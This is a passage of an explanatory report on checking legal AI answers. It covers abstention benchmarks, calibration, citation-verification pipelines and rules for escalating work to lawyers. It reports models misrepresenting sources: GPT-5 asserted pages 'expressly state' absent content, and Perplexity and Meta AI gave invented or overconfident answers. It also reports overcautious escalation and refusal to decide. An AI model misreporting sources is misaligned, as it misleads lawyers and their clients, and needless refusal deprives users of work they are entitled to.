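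Demir gave ten models all 5,314 test items, first in their original form and then with a sixth option, "none of these". In the second version, he replaced the right holding in 1,670 items with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" correct. In one altered item, a court cites *In re Bernal* as it refuses to introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight. All six generative (text-writing) models chose the substitute, a holding about late claims and late remedies.

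The other four were decision models, a type that TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. A decision model is built on a language model but writes no text. It takes a passage, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe trains Jev to make these probabilities match outcomes, not to please human raters. Three of the four decision models chose "none" for the *Bernal* item.

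One open imitation of Jev does this with proper scoring rules, such as squared error, which give a model the best average score when it reports its true chance of being right. If an option has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty under squared error is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Ordinary benchmarks don't penalize this overconfidence.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when a right one was listed | Accuracy |
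|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
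| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

When no listed holding was right, the generative models still picked one in 38% to 86% of items. Jev, the most cautious model, did so in 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the items that had a right answer. Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they make this error. The decision models d1-ultra and pplx-decider were within a point of each other on accuracy, but pplx-decider picked a holding far more often when none was right.

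The probabilities that decision models gave to "none" separated items with no right holding from the others fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89, so a user can choose how cautious to make the models. But they are not necessarily better at abstaining. When Demir set pplx-decider to abstain wrongly as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, it recognised 57.7% of the items with no right holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. The clearer advantages of decision models are the adjustable threshold and the price. On the original task, pplx-decider matched Gemini's accuracy at one fifty-fifth of the cost.

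Most of the generative models were small and cheap, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level other than off. The results therefore don't show how a leading model such as Claude Fable 5.2 would do, particularly with time to reason. The experiment also tests only one way that authority can be missing. A case that has been overruled or comes from the wrong state might be easier or harder to reject. Memory of the cases explains little of the scores, since replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 points.

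A firm that cannot send client material to an outside service could run a similar model itself. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 items in about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card. Its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, and it then abstained about as often as Jev. Training on the correct answers instead gave higher accuracy (74.9% against 63.8%), but the model also picked a holding more often when none was right (38.1% against 31.2%).

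### Requiring two models to agree

A decision model costs so little that a firm can use one to check every answer from a generative model. Demir tested an agreement gate, which accepts an answer only when both models choose the same option and sends everything else to a person. The results below are given per 100 items and come from a test on 3,720 items, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the main model and pplx-decider as the check.

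| | Gemini alone | With the agreement gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Total cost at *k* = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Total cost at *k* = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Total cost at *k* = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

A review is unnecessary here if the item went to a person even though the right holding was on the list. The gate prevents 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.08 times (9.7/9.0) as bad as an unnecessary review. Nearly any lawyer would put the ratio higher than that. Demir knows of no study that has measured this ratio, *k*, for legal research, and chose 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

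This score favors caution more than the basic threshold rule does, because it penalizes only unnecessary reviews. The basic rule penalizes every review, including those of items with no right holding. Some of the 9.0 citations that the gate stops have no right holding, and a lawyer still has to spend time on them. If none of them had one, the gate would add 18.7 reviews in total and the break-even point would be about 2.1, so the gate would still be well worth having at *k* = 5.

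The figures also depend on how often the right authority is missing, and Demir removed it from 31% of items. If a firm's searches nearly always find the right case, the gate will prevent fewer errors, and a larger share of the reviews it triggers will be unnecessary.

In the 9.4 wrong citations that remain, both models chose the same wrong holding. Reducing that number further takes much more human work. At *k* = 10, the cheapest policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

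### Confident errors

A generative model in normal use gives no probability, so a developer might ask it for one. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence with each answer. On items with no correct holding, it picked one anyway 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Discarding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% reduced its wrong picks to a level similar to that of a decision-model check. But a developer can find that cut-off only by testing on questions with known answers, since the stated confidence is not a real probability.

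Stated confidence did even worse on Indian contract law. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 short cases to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI through their public interfaces. They took the facts from known disputes and removed the names and dates. Each system had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and its confidence from 1 to 10. John and colleagues counted wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10 as high-confidence errors.

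| System | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 of 60 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 19 | 19 |

A rule that released only answers with a confidence of at least 9 would have stopped three of ChatGPT's errors, five of Perplexity's and none of Meta AI's.

The last ten cases concerned specific performance, a court order that makes a party carry out a contract. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to grant it, but a 2018 amendment made it the general rule, with exceptions. ChatGPT got seven of these right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. In one case, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal without first notifying the seller, and then sued for the cost. The amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity's answer gave a made-up period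 of seven days.

Another case depended on whether the amendment covers contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, which reopened the question. The right response was to report that the law was unsettled, but Meta AI gave a definite answer with a confidence of 10.

John and colleagues suggest that the large number of older judgments in the training text outweighs the newer statute. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each system also made mistakes on the ten cases about damages and contract terms, and scored only one case lower on the amendment. The counts of high-confidence errors cover all 60 cases, so they don't show that the systems were more overconfident about the amended law. The prompt also told each system to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which discourages doubt. There is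 stronger evidence that a high confidence score was little assurance that an answer was correct, least of all with Meta AI.

Decision models can be overconfident too. *Commit or Abstain?* cites one study in which Jev's confidence stayed high when it had no relevant information, and another in which the calibration of decision models shifted with the wording of the question. Artificial Analysis's index of decision models now tests whether a decision holds when someone reorders or rewords the options or negates the question. A firm could run the same check on its own tool. If swapping "two years" and "three years" in a list changes the answer, neither probability is reliable.

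### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from a tool's record, without assuming that its probabilities are calibrated. Suppose lawyers have established the right answers to 99 past questions, and the firm wants the right answer to pass the threshold 90% of the time.

1. For each past question, record the probability that the tool gave to the right option.
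2. Sort these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Say it is 0.35.
3. For each new question, keep every option with a probability of at least 0.35.
4. If exactly one option remains, release it. Otherwise, send the question to a lawyer.

If the tool assigns a 92% probability to a two-year limit and 5% to a three-year limit, only the two-year limit remains and the tool releases that answer. If it assigns them 55% and 40%, both remain and a lawyer decides.

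The guarantee follows from ranking the new question with the 99 old ones by the probability the tool gave each right answer. If the new question is the same sort as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case step 3 keeps the right answer. This holds even if the tool is badly overconfident. Such a tool often gives the right option a very low probability when it errs, which lowers the threshold, so step 3 keeps more options and more questions go to a lawyer.

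The guarantee covers all questions, not just the released answers. Out of 100 questions, the tool might rule out the right option on ten. If it releases 50 answers, including those ten, 20% of the released answers are wrong.

A variant called conformal risk control limits released errors directly. The firm chooses the lowest threshold at which

(*W* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of past questions, *W* is how many of them the tool would have released with a wrong answer, and α is the target. With 999 past questions and a target of 2%, the threshold must allow no more than 19 released errors. On average, the tool will then release a wrong answer to at most 2% of new questions.

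Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions carries no information and a new question could just as well have been one of the old ones. A change in the law breaks that assumption. Suppose 5% of a firm's questions concern the time limit for property damage claims, and the tool has always correctly answered "three years" with high confidence. The legislature then cuts the period to two years. The tool still answers "three years" with 97% confidence because its database contains the old section, which clearly sets that limit. These answers are now all wrong, and the rate of released errors rises from 2% to about 7%. The threshold stays the same because neither the tool's confidence nor the old test questions have changed.

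Statisticians can correct for a change in the mix of questions by giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. This doesn't help when an amendment has changed the right answers. Lawyers then have to answer the affected test questions again under the new law.

Until they have done so, the safe course is to treat the amended section as a new subject with no record. Under the formula, a 2% target then requires the tool to abstain until *n* reaches 49 if it has made no errors (*W* = 0), or 99 if it has made one. A national advice service might collect 49 checked questions in a day, but a small firm that receives three a month would need more than a year, and until then a lawyer would have to answer every one.

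## Automatic checks on a draft before it is released

A confidence threshold applies to an answer as a whole, but a brief can contain dozens of citations, any of which may be wrong. Software can check each citation against outside records before the draft leaves the firm. The order matters because most checks depend on the result of an earlier one.

| Check | Data it needs | What it returns | How it breaks |
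|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the citation | The draft | Case name, location, page, court, year, quotation, claim | Skips short forms and unusual formats |
| Confirm that the case exists | An index of decisions | Found or not found | Real cases missing from the index look invented |
| Match the name to the location | Case names in the index | Match or mismatch | Stumbles on abbreviations and typing errors |
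| Compare the quotation | Full text of the decision | Exact match, near match or none | Flags lawful edits, or forgives a changed word |
| Test support for the claim | The cited page | Supported, contradicted or not found | Accepts the right topic with the wrong point |
| Check that it is still good law | Later decisions that cite the case | Overruled, criticised, limited or clear | Misses or mislabels what later courts did |
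| Check that it binds this court | The hierarchy of courts | Binding or merely persuasive | Takes a dissent for the majority's ruling |

### Finding the case and comparing the words

Liu and colleagues give *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) as a typical citation. It lists the case name, where the case is published (997 F.2d 762), the page that supports the point (767), the court (the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit) and the year. An extraction program has to separate these parts and attach the quotation and claim that go with them. If it misses a citation, none of the later checks will cover it. Short forms are a common difficulty. For example, "Id. at 809" means page 809 of whichever case the writer cited last.

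The program then sends the location to a database such as CourtListener, which returns the name of the case at that location, or nothing if it finds no match. A missing match does not necessarily mean that the citation is fake. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers drafted with chatbots, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them. Most of these unmatched citations were numbers that Westlaw and its rival Lexis assign to decisions in their own databases.

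AI checkers differ in how they treat such gaps. Of 132 sound citations that CourtListener could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 as faulty, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 14 when running on Claude Opus 4.8. The better checkers searched other sources. When CourtListener had no match for "2006 WL 644442", GPT-5 searched the web and found a document in another federal case that cited the same decision by the same number. It marked 33 other citations as pending, which is the right result when a checker can find no further evidence.

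Checking that each case name matches its cited location would have exposed *Varghese*, one of the invented cases in *Mata*. For LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a journalist uploaded the *Mata* filing to a commercial checker, which marked all the invented cases as invalid in about 50 seconds. Human errors are harder to classify. GPT-5 found more than ten in the old briefs. One among them, the misspelling of *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe", is harmless, but another, citing volume 216 instead of volume 276, leads the reader to a different case.

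Ordinary text search is better suited than a language model to checking quotations. *Is this Citation on Point?* examined quotations that GPT-5 had accepted although the citation gave the wrong page. In 92% of them, the quoted words appeared nowhere on that page, so a plain search would have flagged them. But an exact search can also flag acceptable quotations, because lawyers may alter a quotation if they mark the change, as in "[T]he" for a new capital letter, and scanned decisions contain misread characters. A search loose enough to allow these differences may also miss a changed word. Liu and colleagues planted misquotations of this kind, such as "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs".

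### Testing whether the passage supports the claim

This check requires reading, so developers give it to a language model. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 model configurations on real citations altered for the test. On court opinions, the models caught 95–100% of citations switched to an unrelated case and 74–93% of those switched to another case cited nearby. They did much worse when only the page number was wrong, which explains the high acceptance rates given earlier. Some of those misses may not be errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts agreed with the test's labels 84–88% of the time.

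The models often accepted a page because it came from the right dispute. In one item, GPT-5 had to check a quotation about reading statements in context against a page that discussed casino competition in Atlantic City. It approved the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that the page does not contain. For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something absent from it. A checking tool should therefore show the lawyer the passage itself and leave out the model's account of it.

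A stricter prompt told the models to look for the quoted words rather than accept a matching topic. With it, GPT-4.1 caught 66.2% of citations to the wrong page of a court opinion, up from 38.4%, but it also flagged 22.7% of correct citations, up from 11.2%. The paper concludes that the prompt makes models more likely to flag any citation, correct or not. That is true of GPT-4.1 but hardly of Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 51.5% of the wrong pages, up from 36.5%, and flagged 5.1% of correct citations, up from 4.1%.

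Models do much better when they receive the whole decision and a single claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the notes in parentheses that often follow a citation. A language model wrote 849 claims that the decisions support, then distorted them to produce the rest. Half of the claims contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's holding to a dissent. Another quarter have no basis in it, because the model added a precedent the court never cited, an argument it never discussed or a detail it never gave.

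Seven models labeled each claim as supported, refuted or not found. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and the least accurate, Llama 3.3 70B, 81%. Together, the models mislabeled only 4.3% of refuted claims as supported, but 15.4% of claims with no basis. Added precedents were the hardest to spot, with an average accuracy of 72% and only 24% for Llama.

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and found that the models often relied on legal knowledge from their training. One claim described an appeal as "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the section number of that offence, so the right label was "not found", but models often chose "supported". Many lawyers would make the same choice, and some of the measured error comes from how strict the test is.

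Accuracy on real drafts would probably be lower than 97%. Gemini 3 Flash had also picked out the genuine notes on which the claims were modelled, which may have helped it, and no model had to find the decision or work out which claim to test. Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models because only eight claims were misjudged by all seven. But a second model helps less than its own accuracy suggests, because the models tended to misjudge the same claims. Three or more models misjudged 290 claims. If their errors had been unrelated, their accuracy scores imply about 50 such claims and practically none misjudged by all seven. Shared wrong answers also passed the agreement gate.

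### Is it still good law, and does it bind this court?

CourtListener does not record whether later courts have rejected a decision. A firm needs a citator for that, such as Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw or BCite on Bloomberg Law. The citators' editors read later decisions and attach warnings. Shepard's now also has an "At Risk" signal, which marks a case that relied on a decision that was later overruled (LexisNexis, 2025).

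Citators often disagree. Paul Hellyer compared these three services and found that the results for a case with negative treatment "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using" (reviewed in Niedringhaus, 2019, *Is it a "Good" Case?*).

Language models are not yet a proven substitute. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on 239 of Hellyer's examples, giving them the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The best model chose the right one of five broad categories 79.1% of the time but identified only 21 of the 30 precedents that were no longer valid.

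In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models what looks like an easier task. They supplied the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled an earlier case and asked the models whether each decision had overruled that case. GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 178 of 236 pairs and wrongly answered no for 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to decide in 131. When asked to name the overruled case, GPT-5 succeeded for 82% of decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

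Someone still has to read each warning, because a later court may reject one holding in a case without affecting the others. The equivalent check for statutes compares citations with a list of amendments, which catches the shop owner's outdated section.

A program can check whether a case binds the court by looking up the deciding court in a table of which courts follow which. This can show that a Tennessee ruling doesn't bind a Kansas court. The table doesn't show whose law governs the dispute, or whether the cited words come from the majority opinion. In PARCEL, two of the seven models caught only 77% of the claims that swapped a majority with a dissent. Neither *Is this Citation on Point?* nor the benchmark of Liu and colleagues tests for binding force.

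### All the citation checks in one run

That benchmark, LePhantomCite, comes closest to the work of a real checker. It has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from the old appellate briefs and planted errors in half of them. Language models wrote the other 300, each of which states a case's holding. GPT-5 worked as an agent, meaning it chose its own searches, opened decisions and kept a running list of what it had verified.

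On the 390 excerpts reserved for testing, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of warnings that point to real errors, and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Rearranging the F1 formula gives *P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408. The published precision is also 40.8%, so about six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false.

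| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

A law firm might prefer GPT-5 even though Claude Opus 4.8 has the higher F1. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 misses about 16 and gives roughly 122 false warnings, while Claude Code misses 37 and gives 20 false warnings. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice if one missed error is worse for the firm than about five false warnings.

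Checking this way is slow. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation. At that rate, the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would need over 4,000 steps. The test allowed 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 reached that limit on 29.5% of excerpts. Of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues analysed, 36.7% were in citations GPT-5 had not finished checking when its steps ran out. Another 30.6% came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. It also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of excerpts. A fixed program that worked through the list of extracted citations would avoid the early stops and the repeats, and could use the model only where a passage needs reading.

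### Commercial checkers

Firms can get such a tool ready-made. Black describes seven in *Fighting Hallucinations*, some of them free and one starting at $19.99 per document. She advises firms to ask which case-law database a product relies on, but gives no accuracy figures for any of the seven. Clearbrief scores how well each sentence matches its source and flags low scores, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced another new tool in October.

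Vendors' own assurances are weak evidence. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) compared old and new versions of vendors' web pages. LexisNexis had promised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" in the title of a 2024 post, and later changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy". One attorney quoted the original post to a court to justify relying on the product, and was fined $3,500. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies test a checker with LePhantomCite before buying it, and a law firm could do the same.

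### What paywalls do to a checker

American judgments are in the public domain, but the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. The page numbers that lawyers cite often come from a commercial publisher's layout, so free copies may lack them. In LePhantomCite, 19.9% of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

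One excerpt quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. GPT-5 found both phrases in the decision but could not confirm the page, because CourtListener's copy had no page markers. In an earlier version of the test, GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page references. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson blamed this on the missing page numbers rather than the model.

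A citation checker with licensed access to commercial legal databases has fewer gaps in its coverage. Clearbrief searches databases from LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex, though its users have to upload any case that only Westlaw holds. People without a lawyer account for most of the known court cases on invented citations, but they seldom have such access. As a result, they face more false alarms on real but obscure decisions, which newer models cite more often.

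Canada has made its case law more open than the United States has. Its free database, CanLII, covers every Canadian jurisdiction, and an Ontario tribunal reasonably remarked that confirming a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so a free checking program cannot use it.

### Why most warnings can be false

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty. A firm's real drafts should contain far fewer errors, so a larger share of the same checker's warnings would be false alarms.

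Suppose a firm's drafts contain 1,000 citations a month, of which 20 are faulty. Its checker catches 85% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It produces 17 correct warnings and 98 false ones (10% of 980), so only 15% of its warnings point to real errors. If 250 of the 1,000 citations were faulty, the same checker would produce about 212 correct warnings and 75 false ones, so 74% of its warnings would point to real errors.

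In general, if *q* is the share of citations that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound citations that the checker flags,

precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Half of this firm's warnings would be right only if *f* fell to 1.7%. The lowest *f* in *Is this Citation on Point?* was 4.1%, and the model with that rate missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong page references in court opinions.

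If each warning takes six minutes to resolve, the firm spends eleven and a half hours a month on them, nearly ten of those on sound citations. A lawyer who sees almost six false warnings for each real one may begin to dismiss them at a glance. If she wrongly dismisses half of the real warnings, the firm corrects eight or nine of its 20 errors instead of 17. The three errors that triggered no warning are also more dangerous than before, because the draft containing them has now passed a check.

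The firm can reduce this waste by grouping warnings by the check that raised them. A citation that gives the name of a different case is nearly always a real mistake, and a lawyer can confirm it in a minute. She should not have to search for it among holdings that a model has flagged as doubtful and notices that a case is missing from a free database.

### Cases the draft leaves out

Every check so far starts from a citation in the draft, so these checks can miss a relevant case that the draft omits. Suppose the shop owner's lawyer misses the nine-day deadline and argues in a brief that the two-year limit does not cover damage that occurred before the legislature shortened the period. The brief cites five decisions, all of which exist, support the brief's claims about them and remain good law. But last spring the state's supreme court rejected the same argument in a case the brief never mentions,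 and the checker raises no warning. A citator would reveal the case only if the supreme court had discussed one of the five decisions.

Finding a relevant case that the draft missed takes a second search that starts from the facts and the legal question. A search that starts from the draft tends to return cases related to those already in it. Using a different database also helps. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) compared the search results of six legal databases. According to the summary in ABA Journal, an average of 40% of the cases in the top ten appeared in only one database, and 7% appeared in five or six. Lexis and Westlaw shared 28%. These figures show that one database's first page of results is a poor guide to what other cases exist. They don't show how many important cases a single search misses, because a case that only one database returns may be irrelevant and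 the search engines have changed since the study.

The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many relevant cases both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population this way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one search finds *a* relevant cases, the other finds *b*, and *m* are in both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. With eight cases in the first list, six in the second and four in both, the estimate is 12. The searches found ten different cases between them, so about two are probably missing.

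The formula assumes the searches are independent. In practice, well-known cases rank high in every search, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two searches by the same model in the same database might return exactly the same cases and still miss the supreme court's decision.

A second search also produces false alarms, since most of the extra cases will not matter. The firm can shorten the list by keeping only decisions that bind the court and concern the same provision. If the draft omits one of these decisions, the firm should hold the draft until a lawyer has read the decision.

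## Deciding which work goes to a person

By this stage, a draft may have a low confidence score, fail a citation check, or omit a case that a second search found. Each is a reason to involve a lawyer, but if a firm sends every doubtful draft to its lawyers, it saves little time, and they may not reach the urgent ones. The firm needs a policy on which drafts to escalate, meaning send to a person instead of releasing.

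A legal AI system can escalate work to a lawyer based on a rule or a score. The rule covers any matter with a certain feature, such as a running deadline, however good the answer looks. The score triggers escalation when the system's confidence is low or an automatic check fails.

### Rules and scores

Five features of a legal matter justify a fixed rule.

| The rule fires when | Why high confidence is not enough |
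|---|---|
| A deadline is running | The client cannot revive a lost claim |
| The jurisdiction is missing | The answer may be right somewhere else |
| The statute changed recently | The database and the test record may predate the change |
| Authorities conflict | There may be no settled answer to be confident about |
| The next step is irreversible | A correction would come too late |

The last rule has to run before the system files or sends anything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that handing a decision to a person helps most before the system commits to an action, and may help less as the consequences accumulate.

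The shop owner's question triggers the first and third rules. A confidence score would not help her, because it can be high even when the system relies on an outdated section. Rules catch this kind of error if the software has the facts they need. If she doesn't say when the damage happened, the software cannot detect that a deadline is close, so a missing date has to trigger an escalation too.

Rules miss situations their writers did not foresee. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority has authorised a firm called LawFairy, which applies encoded immigration rules and flags questions of judgement, such as an applicant's credibility, for a person. In *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), the lawyer Sönke Lund warns that such a system may not recognise that the facts fall under an exception its rules don't contain. A confidence score can sometimes catch these situations. If the shop owner's premises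 were a houseboat, they might not trigger any rule, but the system's confidence could drop because the cases it retrieved all concern buildings.

Working systems use both. The same regulator barred Garfield, an AI law firm that recovers debts of up to £10,000, from proposing case law, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. In Utah, a Doctronic pilot renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes hard stops for controlled substances, and the system also escalates individual requests that it classifies as unsuitable. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) describes a system for discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, that escalates when uncertainty exceeds 0.4 or a check fails. It recommends recalibrating that threshold every month. An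 amendment can take effect weeks before the next recalibration, so the rule on recent changes has to work independently of the score.

The figures usually reported for score triggers can make them look better than they are. Saka (2026), who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* to test a system that predicts whether the court found a violation. With a 95% accuracy target, the system cleared 14% of cases without review and was right on 96.8% of them. It sent 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong to a person, but it sent 86% of all cases, and picking the same number at random would have caught about 86% of the errors. An untuned version sent 71% of cases and caught 72% of the errors, hardly better than random selection.

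An average error rate can also hide where the errors are. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that assesses audit risk from company filings. The model sent 52 of 310 filings to manual review and got five of the other 258 wrong (1.94%). All five errors were among the 76 filings it marked positive, an error rate of 6.6%, while the 182 it cleared as negative were all correct. Saka's system similarly missed its accuracy target for the rarer outcome, no violation, in 46% of trials. A legal tool therefore needs separate thresholds for different answers, such as "you still have time" and "you are too late".

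### Who applies the threshold

A developer might instruct a language model to escalate to a person when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models handle that choice on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each model made a prediction, usually with a note on how accurate such predictions were, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

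The accuracy above which models acted more often than they escalated varied widely. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, so it tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certainly right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. Without the accuracy note, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of conditions.

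Telling models how much worse an error was than an escalation helped, mainly when they also had time to reason. GPT-5-mini with more reasoning made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%, when told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation. Further training brought another model to almost 100%, but only because each case came with an accuracy figure and the model just had to do the arithmetic. Without the figure, it fell to about 84%. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software can compare a probability with a threshold without error, so the model should only supply the probability.

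### Learning to defer

A low confidence score shows that the system may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. They call their method learning to defer, because the system learns from the person's record as well as its own. The ordinary confidence threshold is the special case in which the person performs equally well on every item.

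*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train such a system on past cases, each with the right answer and the expert's decision.

1. The developer adds "defer" to the list of answers the model can give.
2. For every case, training rewards the model for the right answer.
3. Where the expert also got the case right, training rewards "defer" as well.
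4. With enough data, the model defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's own best answer.

A model trained this way can concentrate on the cases that the expert finds hard. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that this makes the system fragile, because the model becomes weakest on the cases it normally hands over and has to answer them itself if the experts are on leave. They instead train the model on all cases and use a second model to predict human error. This design is safer for a law firm, where one specialist's holiday can leave a practice area unstaffed.

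The threshold for releasing an answer changes once the reviewer can be wrong. Releasing an answer still costs *k*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is its chance of being right and *k* the cost of an error. Escalating it costs *c* for the review plus *k·h* for the reviewer's own mistakes, where *h* is the reviewer's error rate. The system should therefore escalate when

*k*(1 − *p*) > *k·h* + *c*

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*k*. With *k* = 10, *h* = 0.05 and *c* = 1, the system escalates answers below 0.85. A perfect reviewer would put the threshold at 0.90. An answer at 0.87 now goes out unreviewed, because releasing it costs 1.3 on average and escalating it costs 1.5.

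Using a single value of *h* is a simplification, since questions that are hard for the system are often hard for the lawyer too. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the available generalist would get the question wrong 35% of the time. Releasing the answer costs 4.0 and escalating it to the generalist costs 4.5, so the rule would release an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong, which no firm should do. The rule gives this result because it compares only two options. Escalating to a specialist with a 5% error rate, whose time costs three times as much as the generalist's, lowers the total to 3.5.

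The value of *h* also depends on whether the lawyer reads the system's answer before forming her own view. If she does, automation bias may lead her to repeat the system's mistakes, making her error rate higher than usual on the items that need her review.

### More escalations than reviewers

The threshold does not depend on how many lawyers are free. Suppose a firm has three reviewing lawyers, each with six hours a day for review. At 20 minutes an item, they can review 54 items a day. If the system escalates 70 a day, the backlog grows by 16 items a day and reaches 224 after 14 working days.

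A first-come, first-served queue of 224 items takes more than four days to clear. If the shop owner's question joins the back, a lawyer reaches it on the fifth working day. The owner has seven working days left, and the firm needs four of them to confirm the limit and prepare the claim, so the lawyer must start by the fourth day. She loses the claim because of the wait, even though the system detected the problem and escalated it correctly.

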